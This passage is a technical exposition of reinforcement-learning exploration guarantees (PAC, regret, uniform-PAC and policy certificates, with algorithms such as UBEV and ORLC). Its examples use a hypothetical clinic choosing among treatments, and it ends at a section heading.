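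Dann and colleagues conclude that a learner whose expected regret grows more slowly than T on every bandit problem must try every option infinitely often. If the learner had some chance of abandoning an option for good after finitely many trials, it would also have some chance of doing so in a task where that option is the best, and it would then lose a fixed amount in every later episode. A high-probability guarantee doesn't require infinite retrying, because it allows the learner to wrongly abandon an option in a fraction δ of runs.

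Dann and colleagues also report endless retrying in UCBVI and in UCRL2, an older optimistic algorithm for multi-step tasks. They describe the bonuses as proportional to √(ln T / n), where T is the number of episodes so far, so the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. This description fits UCBVI less well than it fits UCB. Azar and colleagues calculate UCBVI's bonus from a total run length fixed in advance, and their algorithm never raises an estimate, so an action doesn't become more attractive during the planned run because the learner hasn't tried it recently. But the guarantee ends with that run. A clinic that wants to continue has to recalculate the bonuses with a longer run length, which makes them larger.

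In practice, the timing of these errors is a stronger objection than their number. At ln T growth, the UCB clinic would need about 10^543 patients to make the 10,000 ε-errors that the PAC bound allows, far more than any real clinic will treat. Its 110 patients in a million is also far fewer than the 958 to whom R-MAX gave the worst treatment. But a patient who arrives after years of successful operation can still get a treatment with a long record of failure, and a regret bound gives no date after which this will stop.

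### Turning a regret bound into a PAC guarantee

One reply is that, as Steier says, sufficiently tight regret analyses can be converted back into PAC guarantees. Jin and colleagues show how. The clinic randomly picks one of the T policies it has used, as when converting a limit on errors into an output guarantee. On average, the chosen policy's gap is R(T)/T. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds three times its average with probability at most 1/3, so the chosen policy has a gap of at most 3R(T)/T with probability at least 2/3. If regret grows as √T, reaching a gap below ε with this probability takes on the order of 1/ε² episodes.

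With Markov's inequality, lowering the failure probability δ from 1/3 to 0.05 takes about 44 times as many episodes, because the average gap must be ε/20 instead of ε/3. *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) uses a method that needs fewer episodes. It repeats the whole run about 3 ln(1/δ) times, estimates the return of each resulting policy, and keeps the best. For δ = 0.05 that is nine runs, plus the data for the estimates. In a clinic, nine groups of patients would go through the early exploration, because each run would start from scratch.

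The conversion works even for the square-number learner. A policy picked at random from its first million gives the best treatment with probability 0.999. But this output guarantee covers only the chosen policy. By the time that policy is chosen, 1,000 patients have already had the worst treatment, and later patients are safe only because the clinic has stopped learning. If the clinic let the learner continue, patient 1,002,001 would get the worst treatment.

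The clinic must also make the random choice only once. *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (2019) defines its output as a stochastic policy that mixes all past policies equally. If the clinic drew a new policy from such a mixture for each patient, the expected gap would be 0.0005, which satisfies any reasonable ε, but one in every thousand future patients would get the worst treatment.

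A regret bound limits the number of ε-errors in the first T episodes to at most R(T)/ε, because each error adds more than ε to the regret. For the square-number learner at ε = 0.1, this limit is 5,000 after a million patients, and the true number is 1,000. But the limit grows with T, whereas a PAC bound on N_ε has to hold for an unlimited run. Steier's claim is therefore correct for his own definition of PAC, which concerns the policy the algorithm outputs, but false for the definition that counts errors.

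### When a sum is the right measure

Regret is the right measure when losses add up and a gain in one episode can make up for a loss in another. For example, a company learning which advertisements to show receives all the revenue, and a click lost today costs it about as much as a click lost next month. If it occasionally retries a poor advertisement and finds that tastes have changed, it is better off overall. A PAC bound would serve this company worse, because over billions of page views the small permanent loss the bound permits could exceed the cost of all the exploration.

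Steier describes regret as suited to long interactions in which occasional mistakes are tolerable. Some medical decisions fit this description. If the clinic treats a minor infection, and a patient who doesn't recover can get an effective drug the next day, a failed treatment means one more day of illness. A health service might reasonably add up those days and judge that giving 1,000 patients the worst treatment is no worse than giving 10,000 patients standard care.

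Summing losses is harder to defend when a failure is permanent. Dann and colleagues give the example of drug treatment, where a few severe complications should be distinguished from many minor side effects. Regret is the same in both cases whenever the total losses match. But slightly better chances for thousands of other patients don't compensate a patient left disabled by the worst treatment.

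## Uniform-PAC and the count of mistakes at every accuracy

A PAC bound limits the number of mistakes at a single tolerance, which the designers choose before the first patient arrives. With ε = 0.1, giving a patient standard care never counts as a mistake, and giving the worst treatment counts the same as giving one whose gap is barely above 0.1. In 2017 Dann and colleagues proposed *uniform-PAC*, a criterion that limits the number of mistakes at every tolerance at once.

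An algorithm is uniform-PAC for a failure probability δ if some function F, polynomial in 1/ε, ln(1/δ) and the size of the task, satisfies

P( N_ε > F(1/ε, ln(1/δ)) for at least one ε > 0 ) ≤ δ.

This is stricter than a collection of ordinary PAC bounds, one for each ε. With such a collection and δ = 0.05, up to 5 percent of clinics could exceed the limit at ε = 0.1 and a different 5 percent at ε = 0.01. Over infinitely many tolerances, every clinic might exceed some limit. Under uniform-PAC, 95 percent of clinics stay within every limit. The algorithm also receives only δ and has to meet the limits for all ε in the same run, so it can't tailor its behavior to one tolerance as R-MAX does.

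Suppose the example clinic's budget, N_ε ≤ 100/ε², holds uniformly. The table compares it with a PAC bound for ε = 0.1 alone.

| Size of gap | Patients allowed, PAC at ε = 0.1 | Patients allowed, uniform-PAC |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.4 | 10,000 | 625 |
| above 0.1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| above 0.04 | no limit | 62,500 |
| above 0.01 | no limit | 1,000,000 |

The worst treatment has a gap of 0.50, so each patient who gets it counts as an ε-error for every ε below 0.50. As ε approaches 0.50, the bound on ε-errors falls to 100/0.50² = 400, so at most 400 patients get the worst treatment. By the same reasoning at 0.05, at most 40,000 patients get anything less than the best treatment.

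Both badly behaved learners from the earlier sections break these limits. The one that gives its first 10,000 patients the worst treatment breaks them at patient 401. The one that gives the worst treatment to every patient whose number is a perfect square breaks them at patient 160,801 (401²).

### What follows from the definition

Theorem 3 of Dann and colleagues lists three consequences for an algorithm whose uniform-PAC bound has the form C₁/ε + C₂/ε², apart from logarithms. All three hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

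- The gap Δ_k approaches zero as k grows.
- The algorithm satisfies a PAC bound for every ε, with the same budget.
- Its regret after T episodes is at most of order √(C₂T) + max(C₁, C₂), again apart from logarithms, for every T.

Convergence follows because the number of ε-errors is finite for each ε, so there is a last one, after which no gap exceeds ε. In the clinic, every nonzero gap is at least 0.05, so only finitely many patients get standard care or the worst treatment, and everyone after them gets the best treatment. Neither PAC nor regret bounds guarantee this.

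The regret bound comes from adding up the gaps in an unusual way. A gap of 0.30 exceeds every ε between 0 and 0.30, so integrating the number of ε-errors over ε adds exactly 0.30 for that episode. The regret is therefore

R(T) = ∫ (number of ε-errors in the first T episodes) dε,

with ε running from 0 to H. There can't be more than T errors in T episodes, and the uniform-PAC budget allows at most C/ε². This gives

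R(T) ≤ ∫ min(T, C/ε²) dε.

The two limits are equal at ε = √(C/T). Below that point, T is the smaller one, and the integral is T × √(C/T) = √(CT). Above it, the integral of C/ε² is √(CT) − C/H. Adding them gives

R(T) ≤ 2√(CT) − C/H,

or about 2√(CT). With C = 100 and a million patients, that is 20,000 lost recoveries. The PAC learner that met the same budget at ε = 0.1 alone lost 54,500. A single PAC bound allows every error above ε to be as large as possible, while the uniform version allows fewer errors the larger they are. A C₁/ε term in the budget adds only C₁ times a logarithm. Steier states the conversion as an integral for any budget, so it also works for other rates. A budget that grows as 1/ε³, for instance, gives regret of order T^(2/3).

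The general bound is loose for the clinic, which has only two gaps above zero. At most 400 patients lose 0.50 each and at most 39,600 others lose 0.05 each, so the total loss is at most 200 + 1,980 = 2,180 recoveries, however many patients arrive. This bound can stay fixed only because the guarantee excludes a fraction δ of runs.

The √T rate doesn't contradict the T^(2/3) rate in Theorem 2 of the paper by Dann and colleagues. An algorithm may well perform better than its PAC bound guarantees, but proving that takes more information, which the uniform bound supplies.

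### Why the learner has to keep using its data

A learner that stops using new observations can't be uniform-PAC. Suppose R-MAX tries two treatments on 958 patients each, and they work with probabilities 0.700 and 0.699. In nearly half of runs, the slightly worse treatment does better by chance and every later patient gets it. The number of ε-errors is then infinite for every ε below 0.001, and this happens far more often than δ = 0.05 allows. Testing each treatment on more patients doesn't solve the problem, because two other treatments could be even closer.

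Another reviewer asked whether the older PAC algorithms would qualify as Uniform-PAC without the rule that stops them from learning. The reviewer pointed to MBIE, an optimistic algorithm that uses only the first m observations of each state-action pair. Strehl and Littman, who designed MBIE, wrote in 2008 that they imposed this limit mainly for the proof, and that MBIE performed better in experiments when m was very large or infinite. The existing proofs don't carry over when the limit is removed, because the confidence intervals in these algorithms are valid for only finitely many episodes, but this doesn't settle how well MBIE would perform in practice.

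A learner that never stops needs confidence intervals that stay valid indefinitely. The width of UCB's intervals is proportional to √(ln k / n), where k is the number of episodes so far and n is the number of times the learner has tried the option. The growing ln k keeps the intervals valid, but it also makes UCB keep retrying bad options forever.

The width can instead depend on n alone. The simplest method assigns the nth interval a failure probability of 0.6δ/n². Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds to about 1.64, the total stays below δ even over infinitely many intervals. The resulting width shrinks as √(ln n / n). Dann and colleagues say this is enough for uniform-PAC, although they knew of no algorithm for multi-step tasks that used it.

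"Unifying PAC and Regret" uses a method that gives tighter confidence intervals than dividing the failure probability among single sample sizes. It groups the sample sizes into blocks that double in length (1, 2 to 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 15, and so on) and uses an inequality that covers a whole block at once. The failure probability is then divided among the blocks, and there are only about 20 of them up to a million observations. The resulting interval has a width proportional to √(ln ln n / n) after n observations. By the law of the iterated logarithm, no interval that is valid for every n can shrink at a faster rate.

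For an option the learner has tried 1,000 times, √(ln k / n) is 0.118 after a million episodes and 0.166 after 10^12. The other width, √(ln ln n / n), is 0.044 in both cases. These figures omit constants, which reduce the difference considerably in practice. The second width changes only when the learner tries the option again, which is the property that matters for the criterion.

This makes the number of retries finite. As long as all the intervals are valid, the best treatment's score never falls below its true success rate of 0.70. An inferior treatment's score falls each time the clinic tries it, apart from chance fluctuations, and stays fixed otherwise. Once its interval is narrow enough to keep the score below 0.70, the clinic never chooses it again. But the clinic may also never retry the best treatment if its early results are misleadingly poor, because its score can't rise while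 it goes untried.

One reviewer objected that the block method, which statisticians call *peeling*, was old, and that intervals from another technique, the Laplace method, are narrower until n is huge. This is a fair criticism of how much the iterated logarithm contributes to fast learning, but it doesn't affect the uniform-PAC argument, where even the cruder √(ln n / n) width is enough. The reviewer first recommended rejection, then raised the score after concluding that the separate ideas were known but their combination was new and well executed.

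### UBEV, step by step

UBEV ("upper bounding the expected next state value") was the first algorithm with a useful uniform-PAC guarantee. For each combination of state, action and step, it records the number of visits n, the sum of the rewards, and how often each next state followed. Its interval width is

φ(n) = √( (2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n ),

where ln ln n counts as zero for very small n. Before every episode, UBEV plans backwards from the last step to the first. At step t, it gives each action in each state the score

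min(1, average reward + φ) + min(V_max, average next value + (H − t)φ).

The "average next value" is the mean of the optimistic values that UBEV has computed for step t + 1, weighted by how often each state came next. V_max is the largest of those values. The two caps keep the score from exceeding what is possible. UBEV picks the action with the highest score in each state, and that score becomes the state's value for planning step t − 1. Once it reaches the first step, it has a complete policy. It follows this policy for one episode, updates its records and plans again.

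UBEV puts an interval around the average next value, the only quantity needed for planning, rather than around each transition probability as many earlier algorithms do. This reduces the data requirement by a factor of S. UBEV also updates its policy after every episode, whereas many earlier algorithms update only after some count has doubled.

In the example clinic, with one state, one step and δ = 0.05, UBEV scores each treatment by its observed success rate plus a width of √((2 ln ln n + 7.0) / n), where n is the number of patients who have received it. If the intervals are valid, a treatment's score is at most its true rate plus twice this width. The worst treatment's score therefore stays below 0.70 once its width is below 0.25, which takes about 164 patients. For standard care, the width must fall below 0.025, which takes about 18,500 patients. Both numbers are within the clinic's limits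 of 400 and 40,000, so a budget of 100/ε² is realistic for a problem this small.

The argument for longer tasks has the same structure. When the intervals are valid, UBEV's optimistic estimate is at least the best possible return, so the gap can't exceed the difference between the estimate and the policy's true return. That difference is a sum over states, actions and steps, and each term combines the probability of reaching that state and action at that step with the width of the interval. Pairs that the policy hardly ever reaches contribute less than ε/3 in total. A gap above ε therefore requires a wide interval at some pair that the policy reaches fairly often, and every such episode is likely to add data there. The added data narrows the intervals, so only a limited number of episodes can be ε-errors. Because the algorithm doesn't use ε, the same run satisfies the limit for every ε.

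The resulting bound on the number of ε-errors is, apart from logarithms,

SAH⁴/ε² × min(1 + εS²A, S).

For ε below 1/(S²A), the last factor is at most 2, so the bound is of order SAH⁴/ε². For the task with ten states, five actions and ten steps, the figure of 500,000/ε² therefore holds only for ε below 0.002, which is very small given that the return can be as high as 10. For ε above about 0.018, the last factor is 10 and the figure becomes 5 million/ε². The proof also has a large constant, 9,216 for small ε, which raises the budget there to about 4.6 billion/ε² before logarithmic factors.

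Dann and colleagues also give a lower bound of order SAH³/ε² that applies to every PAC algorithm, and therefore to every uniform-PAC algorithm. For small ε, UBEV's bound is larger by a factor of H, which is ten in this task. ORLC, which Dann, Li and colleagues introduced in their 2019 work on policy certificates, has a sharper bound. UBEV's bound converts to a regret bound of H²√(SAT) plus a fixed term of order H²S³A². In this task, the fixed term is 2.5 million and is the larger of the two until about 12.5 million episodes have passed.

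### How UBEV performed in simulation

Worst-case bounds this large can't predict how UBEV would behave on a typical task, so Dann and colleagues also ran a simulation comparing it with about eight earlier optimistic algorithms. They generated random tasks with 5, 50 and 200 states, three actions and ten steps. From any given state, an action usually led to one of a few next states, and about 85 percent of state-action pairs gave no reward. All the algorithms were given the rewards and had to learn the transitions. They ran for up to 10 million episodes, with settings that met the requirements of their proofs where possible.

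Three of these algorithms, MoRMax, Delayed Q-learning and UCFH, would not have updated their policies even once in 10 million episodes with five states under their proper settings. Dann and colleagues therefore cut the waiting periods by a factor of 1,000 for the first two and a million for UCFH, which invalidated the guarantees but let the algorithms learn something.

UBEV learned much faster than a version of UCBVI that differs from it essentially only in using √(ln k / n) for its intervals. This is the most informative comparison, and it supports the claim that UBEV's narrower intervals help in practice, at least on random tasks of this kind. The plots show one run for each task size, but reruns with other random seeds gave similar results.

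The comparison with the older PAC algorithms is weaker evidence. Their designers chose the settings to make proofs work, and the reviewer who brought up MBIE doubted that the results showed the algorithms at their best. The simulation also measured each policy's average return, not the number of ε-errors. Random tasks probably contain few of the long chains of correct actions that make exploration hard, so they may not reveal how often a learner makes severe mistakes late in a run.

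UBEV also has to know the number of steps H in advance. One reviewer called this a vast simplification, because it lets the algorithm plan backwards from a known end. The assumption suits a fixed-length course of treatment, but not open-ended care for a chronic illness. The definition of uniform-PAC covers bandits and episodic tasks, and Dann and colleagues left the extension to tasks without episodes for future work.

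### Problems too large for a table

UBEV needs a separate record for every state and action. If each patient were described by just 20 yes-or-no items, there would be about a million possible states, and for a long time most patients would be in a state the learner had not seen before. To treat them, the learner has to use what it learned from patients in other states.

The standard method is to describe each option by d numbers, called features, and assume that its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The features might encode a patient's age, kidney function and dose. The learner knows the features and estimates the weights, so every patient provides information about all the options. OFUL, a widely used optimistic algorithm of this type, fits a linear regression to all past observations. It then adds a bonus to each option, proportional to

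√(d ln(k/δ)) × u,

where u measures how poorly the past data cover that option's combination of features.

This bonus contains ln k again. In the tabular case, UBEV could address this by replacing the number of episodes with the number of visits to a particular state-action pair, but a linear model has no such separate count because one regression uses all k observations. He, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, argue that the growing term prevents OFUL from reliably recognizing good options, so it keeps returning to bad ones. Their argument is informal and concerns the interval that the usual analysis provides, and they say only that it "suggests" OFUL isn't uniform-PAC.

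Their solution is to sort the observations into levels. Level 1 is for options with a coverage measure u above 1/2, level 2 for those above 1/4, level 3 for those above 1/8, and so on. After each episode, the learner computes u from the data in level 1 alone. If u is above 1/2, the learner stores the observation there. Otherwise it repeats the test at level 2 with a threshold of 1/4, and continues through the levels until it can store the observation.

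Each stored observation improves the coverage at its level, so level l can hold only about d × 4^l observations, ignoring logarithmic factors, however long the run lasts. The learner fits a separate regression to each level, and the logarithm in each bonus now depends on that level's capacity instead of on k. Each regression gives an optimistic estimate for every option. All these estimates are valid upper bounds, so the learner can use the smallest one for each option, and it picks the option whose smallest estimate is highest.

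The levels also explain the number of ε-errors. An observation reaches level l only if the data at level l − 1 already cover it well, which limits its gap to about √d × 2^(−l), apart from logarithms and constants. Gaps above ε can therefore occur only at levels where 4^l is at most about d/ε², and those levels hold about d × d/ε² observations in total. For linear bandits, He and colleagues therefore prove a bound of order d²/ε². With ten features, this gives the clinic's 100/ε², before logarithms and constants, and it doesn't depend on the number of treatments or possible patients. This stronger guarantee implies regret of order d√T, which matches OFUL's in the worst case apart from logarithms.

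For multi-step tasks, He and colleagues introduce an algorithm called FLUTE, which applies the same method at every step. It requires a *linear* process, in which the rewards and all the transition probabilities are weighted sums of the features. Its bound is of order d³H⁵/ε², which is 100 million episodes for d = 10 features, H = 10 steps and ε = 1. For small ε, this is lower than UBEV's bound only when the task has more than d³H = 10,000 state-action pairs. The corresponding regret bound is of order √(d³H⁴T), where T here is the number of single steps, not episodes. LSVI-UCB, the comparable algorithm without a uniform-PAC guarantee, has a regret bound smaller by a factor of √H.

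Few real quantities are exact weighted sums of known features. *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (Wu, He and Gu, 2023) extends the method to much more general classes of functions. The learner starts with a set of candidate functions, one of which is correct, and discards those that fit the data poorly. For each option, it takes the gap between the highest and lowest predictions of the remaining candidates and uses this gap in place of u to assign observations to levels.

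The bound depends on two properties of the class. The first, d_K, measures the number of distinguishable functions in the class on a logarithmic scale. The second, the *eluder dimension* d_E, is the length of the longest sequence of options in which none is predictable from the ones before it. An option is predictable if any two functions in the class that nearly agree on the earlier options also nearly agree on the new one. If a drug's success rate at each dose could be anything, no dose would be predictable from the others, and d_E would equal the number of doses, as in a table. If the rate is a weighted sum of d features, d_E is about d.

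Wu and colleagues prove a bound of order d_K d_E/ε² for bandits. For linear functions, this equals the d²/ε² bound of He and colleagues and matches a lower bound, so the rate can't be improved. For multi-step tasks, the bound is of order H³ d_K d_E/ε². With ten features and ten steps, that is 100,000 episodes at ε = 1, a thousand times fewer than for FLUTE. However, the two results rest on different assumptions. Wu and colleagues assume that the learner knows the rewards and a family of possible transition rules, and that the true rule is the same at every step.

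These figures count only episodes, not computing time. At each decision, the learner must find the most optimistic of the remaining candidate functions. This is easy for linear functions, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that for general classes the difficulty depends on the structure of the functions and the optimization method. A class of large neural networks would raise this difficulty, and its eluder dimension might be too large for the bound to be meaningful. Steier lists uniform-PAC guarantees for heavily parameterized models, under conditions checkable from data, among the main open problems.

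### Frozen policies and models that are slightly wrong

All these results assume that the class contains the correct function. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) relaxes this by allowing a small error. It assumes that for every policy, the expected reward from any state and action onwards is a weighted sum of d known features, to within an error of κ. When κ is zero, this assumption is weaker than the linear process that FLUTE requires. Adding features can't make the assumption false, though it can do so for some common alternatives.

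Earlier algorithms for this setting either required computations that are infeasible for large problems or needed a simulator that could return to any earlier state. The setting is difficult because the total reward after an action depends on what the learner does afterwards. Suppose the clinic records how well patients did after a certain first drug, then changes how it treats patients in later weeks. The old records no longer show how well the first drug works under the current policy. The learner could rerun those cases with a simulator, but in a clinic it may never see the same patient state twice.

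Ke and colleagues solve this by freezing parts of the policy. In each episode, the learner finds the last step at which it took an action that its data didn't yet cover well. It stores only the state and action at that step and the total reward from there on. Every later state in the episode was already well covered, and the learner never again changes its choices in such states, so the stored totals remain correct.

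The simplest version of the algorithm repeats R-MAX's mistake by freezing its choices, so it has only an ordinary PAC guarantee for one tolerance. The uniform version uses increasingly accurate levels. It freezes its choices separately at each level, then reconsiders them at the next using new data, but only among the actions it found to be nearly optimal at the previous level. If κ is zero, there are infinitely many levels, so learning never stops.

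If κ is above zero, the learner stops at a certain level, because finer distinctions would reflect the model's error and not the task. With κ = 0.001 and ten steps, there are eight levels. The uniform-PAC bound of order d²H⁶/ε² then applies only to gaps that exceed

ε + C√d H²κ ln(H/κ),

where C is a constant that Ke and colleagues don't specify. With ten features, ten steps and κ = 0.001, the second part is about 2.9 × C, in a task where the return is at most 10. An error of one part in a thousand in the model can therefore leave a guarantee that allows permanently poor treatment. There is no limit on the number of smaller gaps, so convergence to the best policy is lost, and the regret bound contains a term that grows in proportion to T. This may overstate how much harm a small error does in practice, but the guarantee itself offers nothing better.

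The other restriction is that transitions must be deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. The starting state and the rewards may still be random. This fits some games and simulated robots, where most of the randomness is in the initial position, but not patients, since two people with identical records can respond differently to the same drug. The proof needs this restriction because, with random transitions, an episode shows only one possible outcome of an action, and the others might lead to states that the data don't cover. Ke and colleagues leave the random case open.

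Freezing improved the results in tests on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and an inverted pendulum. These tests used the single-tolerance version, so they provide no evidence about the uniform one. The uniform version's computing time also grows with the square of the number of episodes, which would become a serious obstacle in a system that learns for years.

### What the clinic may still do

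Dann and colleagues called uniform-PAC the new "gold-standard" for reinforcement learning theory, and it removes the faults they found in PAC and regret bounds. Like those criteria, though, it doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen. The clinic's kth largest gap is at most 10/√k. If the gaps occurred in order from largest to smallest, patient 1,000,000 could lose at most 0.01. But they need not occur in that order, and the largest gap may come last.

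The clinic's 400 patients who get the worst treatment, and the 40,000 in all who get less than the best, may therefore arrive at any time. A learner could give its first million patients the best treatment, give the next 400 the worst, and still satisfy the criterion. Ruling this out requires a limit on each episode's gap that shrinks as k grows, which uniform last-iterate guarantees provide.

Some of UBEV's mistakes can come very late, even though it isn't designed to delay them. Suppose, as in the earlier calculations, that the observed success rates stay exactly at the true ones. By about patient 185,000, UBEV has given the worst treatment to 38 people, and that treatment's score is 0.20 + 0.502 = 0.702. The score stays there while no new data come in, but the best treatment's score falls slowly towards 0.70 as its interval narrows. At around patient 4,000,000, the best treatment's score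 drops below 0.702, and one more person gets the worst treatment. That result lowers the worst treatment's score to 0.696, and UBEV never chooses it again. In the same run, almost 600 of the roughly 4,500 patients who ever get standard care arrive after the millionth patient.

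## Policy certificates and advance notice of each policy's quality

In the UBEV calculation, around patient 4,000,000, one person gets the worst treatment after a long run of patients on the best one. The clinic gets no warning, although UBEV's records contain enough information to give one. By then UBEV has tried the worst treatment on only 38 people, so its interval for that treatment's success rate runs from 0 to 0.702, while the interval for the best treatment runs from 0.698 to 0.702. If the clinic saw the interval for each patient's treatment beforehand, it would notice the width jump from 0.004 to 0.70.

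PAC, regret and uniform-PAC bounds limit the number or the sum of the gaps, but they don't identify which episodes have large gaps. In *Policy Certificates* (2019), Dann and colleagues propose that the learner output a bound on its performance before each episode. If the learner is choosing treatments, for example, a doctor can intervene when the bound is too weak for the next patient.

### What a certificate covers

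A *return certificate* is an interval that contains the return of the policy the learner is about to use. An *optimality certificate* is an upper bound on that policy's gap. An article from the Stanford AI Lab combines the two in one interval, from l to u, that contains both the policy's return and the best possible return. The policy's return is then at least l, and its gap is at most u − l. If the clinic's learner outputs the interval 0.64 to 0.73 for the next patient, the chosen treatment works with probability at least 0.64, and no other treatment is better by more than 0.09.

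Like the gap, a certificate concerns the expected return, not what happens to one patient. Dann and colleagues leave measures of variability to future work, including *conditional value at risk*, the average over a fixed share of the worst outcomes. In the example clinic, this measure would add nothing because the worst 5 percent of outcomes are all failures under any of the three treatments, which makes it zero for each. It would be more useful if the reward distinguished a slow recovery from a severe complication.

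### The two IPOC conditions

The formal criterion is called IPOC, for "individual policy certificates". Before each episode k, the learner outputs its policy, an interval called the return certificate, and an optimality certificate c_k that is at least the width of that interval. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the certificates must be valid, meaning that for every k, the return lies in the interval and Δ_k ≤ c_k.

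Validity alone is trivial to achieve. A learner that announces "between 0 and 1" for every patient is never wrong, and its certificates are useless. IPOC therefore adds a second condition that limits the size of the certificates, in one of two versions:

- *Cumulative version*: for every T, the sum c_1 + … + c_T is at most F(T).
- *Mistake version*: for every ε, the number of episodes with c_k > ε is at most F(ε), over an unlimited run.

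Each gap is at most its certificate, so a limit on the certificates also limits the gaps. The cumulative version therefore implies a regret bound of the same size, and the mistake version implies a uniform-PAC bound with the same budget. The mistake version is stronger. Integrating its budget over ε, as in the conversion from uniform-PAC to regret, gives a cumulative bound. A cumulative bound doesn't imply a mistake bound, because a slowly growing sum can include infinitely many large certificates if they become rare enough.

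IPOC also requires more than uniform-PAC does, because it limits the number of large certificates as well as the number of bad policies, and a certificate can be large even when the gap is zero. With the clinic's budget of 100/ε², certificates may exceed 0.1 for at most 10,000 patients, including those who get the best treatment before the learner has enough data to confirm that it is best.

Certificates also make it easier to obtain one good policy from a long run. With only a limit of 10,000 ε-errors, the clinic had to record 200,000 policies and pick one at random, with a 5 percent chance of a bad pick. If the same limit applies to certificates, at least one of the first 10,001 is no larger than 0.1. The clinic can see which one and keep that policy, with no chance of error beyond the original δ. The cumulative version also allows this, but it takes 40,000 patients to guarantee a certificate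 of 0.1 or less. The clinic's budget converts to a cumulative bound of about 20√T, so the average certificate, and therefore the smallest, is at most 20/√T.

Neither version limits when a large certificate may appear. The learner may still assign the worst treatment to a patient around number 4,000,000, but the clinic would know beforehand that the learner can't guarantee that the treatment is a good one.

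### Two estimates from the same data

Methods already exist for estimating a policy's return from old data, but Dann and colleagues give two reasons why adding one to an existing learner is not enough. First, most of these methods assume that the policy was fixed independently of the data, whereas the learner computes its policy from the same data. An action that did well by chance is more likely to end up in the policy, and the data then overstate its value. Second, the optimality certificate also needs an estimate of the *best possible* return. Evaluating every policy separately is infeasible, since a task with ten states, four actions and ten steps has 4^100, or about 10^60, policies.

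Optimistic algorithms already provide half of the answer. They compute an upper bound on the best possible return and follow the policy that attains it, so only a lower bound on that policy's return is missing. ORLC ("optimistic reinforcement learning with certificates") computes both from one set of records, much like those that UBEV keeps. After n visits to a state-action pair, its basic confidence width is

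φ(n) = √( 0.52 × (1.4 ln ln n + ln(26SA(H + 1 + S)/δ)) / n ),

with a maximum of 1. As in UBEV, the width doesn't grow while a pair goes untried.

ORLC also plans backwards before each episode, as UBEV does, but it gives each action two scores instead of one:

upper = average reward + average upper value of the next state + ψ

lower = average reward + average lower value of the next state − ψ

ORLC limits each action's upper and lower scores to the range from zero to the largest return still possible. It picks the action with the highest upper score, and that action's two scores become the state's upper and lower values. At the first step, the starting state's two values form the return certificate, and their difference is the optimality certificate.

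In the clinic, which has only one step, a version of ORLC with refined widths has ψ = φ(n). The certificate is the width of the chosen treatment's interval, 2φ(n), unless the interval reaches 0 or 1. With δ = 0.05, this width is about 0.15 after 1,000 patients on that treatment and falls to 0.10 after about 2,350. With three treatments, at most about 7,050 certificates can therefore be above 0.1, which is within the clinic's budget of 10,000.

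The lower score is harder to justify in longer tasks because it estimates the value of the current policy, which changes with the data. The upper score estimates the best possible value, which is fixed. A standard remedy is an interval wide enough to cover every possible set of next-state values at once. This widens the interval by a factor of √S, so a ten-state task needs ten times the data for the same precision. ORLC instead bases its lower score on an estimate of the fixed best value and subtracts a bound on how far the current policy could fall short of it. The shortfall is at most the difference between the upper and lower values at the next step, which ORLC has already computed.

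### Why the lower estimate speeds up learning

The lower estimate also allows ORLC to use a smaller bonus in its upper estimate, and so to explore less. In the simplest version of the algorithm, the bonus is

ψ = (1 + √12 σ) φ + 45SH² φ² + D/H.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the next state's upper value, and D is the average difference between the next state's upper and lower values. If all possible next states are about equally valuable, it hardly matters which one follows, so the learner needs little data about the transitions. For example, if every next state is worth 5, σ is 0 and the first term of the bonus is φ. If half are worth 0 and half are worth 10, σ is 5 and the first term is about 18φ, so the learner needs about 335 times as many visits to make that term as small as in the first case.

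The correct σ is that of the best possible next-state values, which the learner doesn't know. It has to use its own upper values instead and add a correction for the error. Azar and colleagues, in a refined variant of UCBVI, obtained this correction indirectly from their regret analysis, which added a term of order √(H³T) to the regret bound. ORLC can calculate a correction directly. The best possible value lies between the lower and upper values, so the error in the upper value is at most their difference. This correction produces the D/H term and removes the √(H³T) term.

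*Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses this quantity to prove its main theorem. The proof depends on a bound on "cumulative certificates", which it builds from the differences between an optimistic and a conservative evaluation.

### The data cost of ORLC

Dann and colleagues prove a mistake-version IPOC bound for ORLC. For every ε, the number of certificates above ε is at most of order

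SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε,

apart from logarithms. The first term matches a lower bound that applies to every algorithm for this type of task, and ORLC was the first algorithm to achieve this rate for PAC and uniform-PAC. UBEV's leading term is larger by a factor of H². One factor of H comes from an easier assumption, because ORLC's transition probabilities are the same at every step and UBEV allows them to vary. The other is a real improvement.

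The second term matters more than one would expect from the name "lower-order term". The table shows both terms for a task with ten states, four actions, ten steps and a maximum return of 10.

| ε | SAH²/ε² | S²AH³/ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.1 | 400,000 | 4,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 40,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 4,000,000,000 | 400,000,000 |

The two terms are equal only at ε = 0.01, a thousandth of the largest possible return, where each is 40 million episodes before constants and logarithms. For any larger ε, the second term is larger and the bound is not of the optimal order. The implied regret bound, √(SAH²T) + S²AH³, has the same weakness. Its fixed term is 400,000, which exceeds the first term until 40 million episodes have passed.

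The constants add to this. In the simplest version of ORLC, with δ = 0.05, the 45SH²φ² term of the bonus alone exceeds 10 for this task until the learner has tried a state-action pair about 38,000 times. Until then, that pair's upper and lower scores are as far apart as they can be.

The refined version has the same guarantee, and Dann and colleagues used it in their tests. On random tasks with 20 states and four actions, it reached the best policy much faster than UBEV and the refined UCBVI variant. This advantage was clear with ten steps per episode and clearer with fifty. These tests compared average rewards, so they support the claim that ORLC learns quickly. A separate test examined its certificates on a bandit with 100 options and no information that distinguishes one episode from the next. ORLC occasionally retried inferior options, and its certificates rose when it did. A monitor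 that only checks whether the incoming patient is unusual would miss these drops in policy quality, because they come from the learner's own exploration.

### Certificates for different kinds of patient

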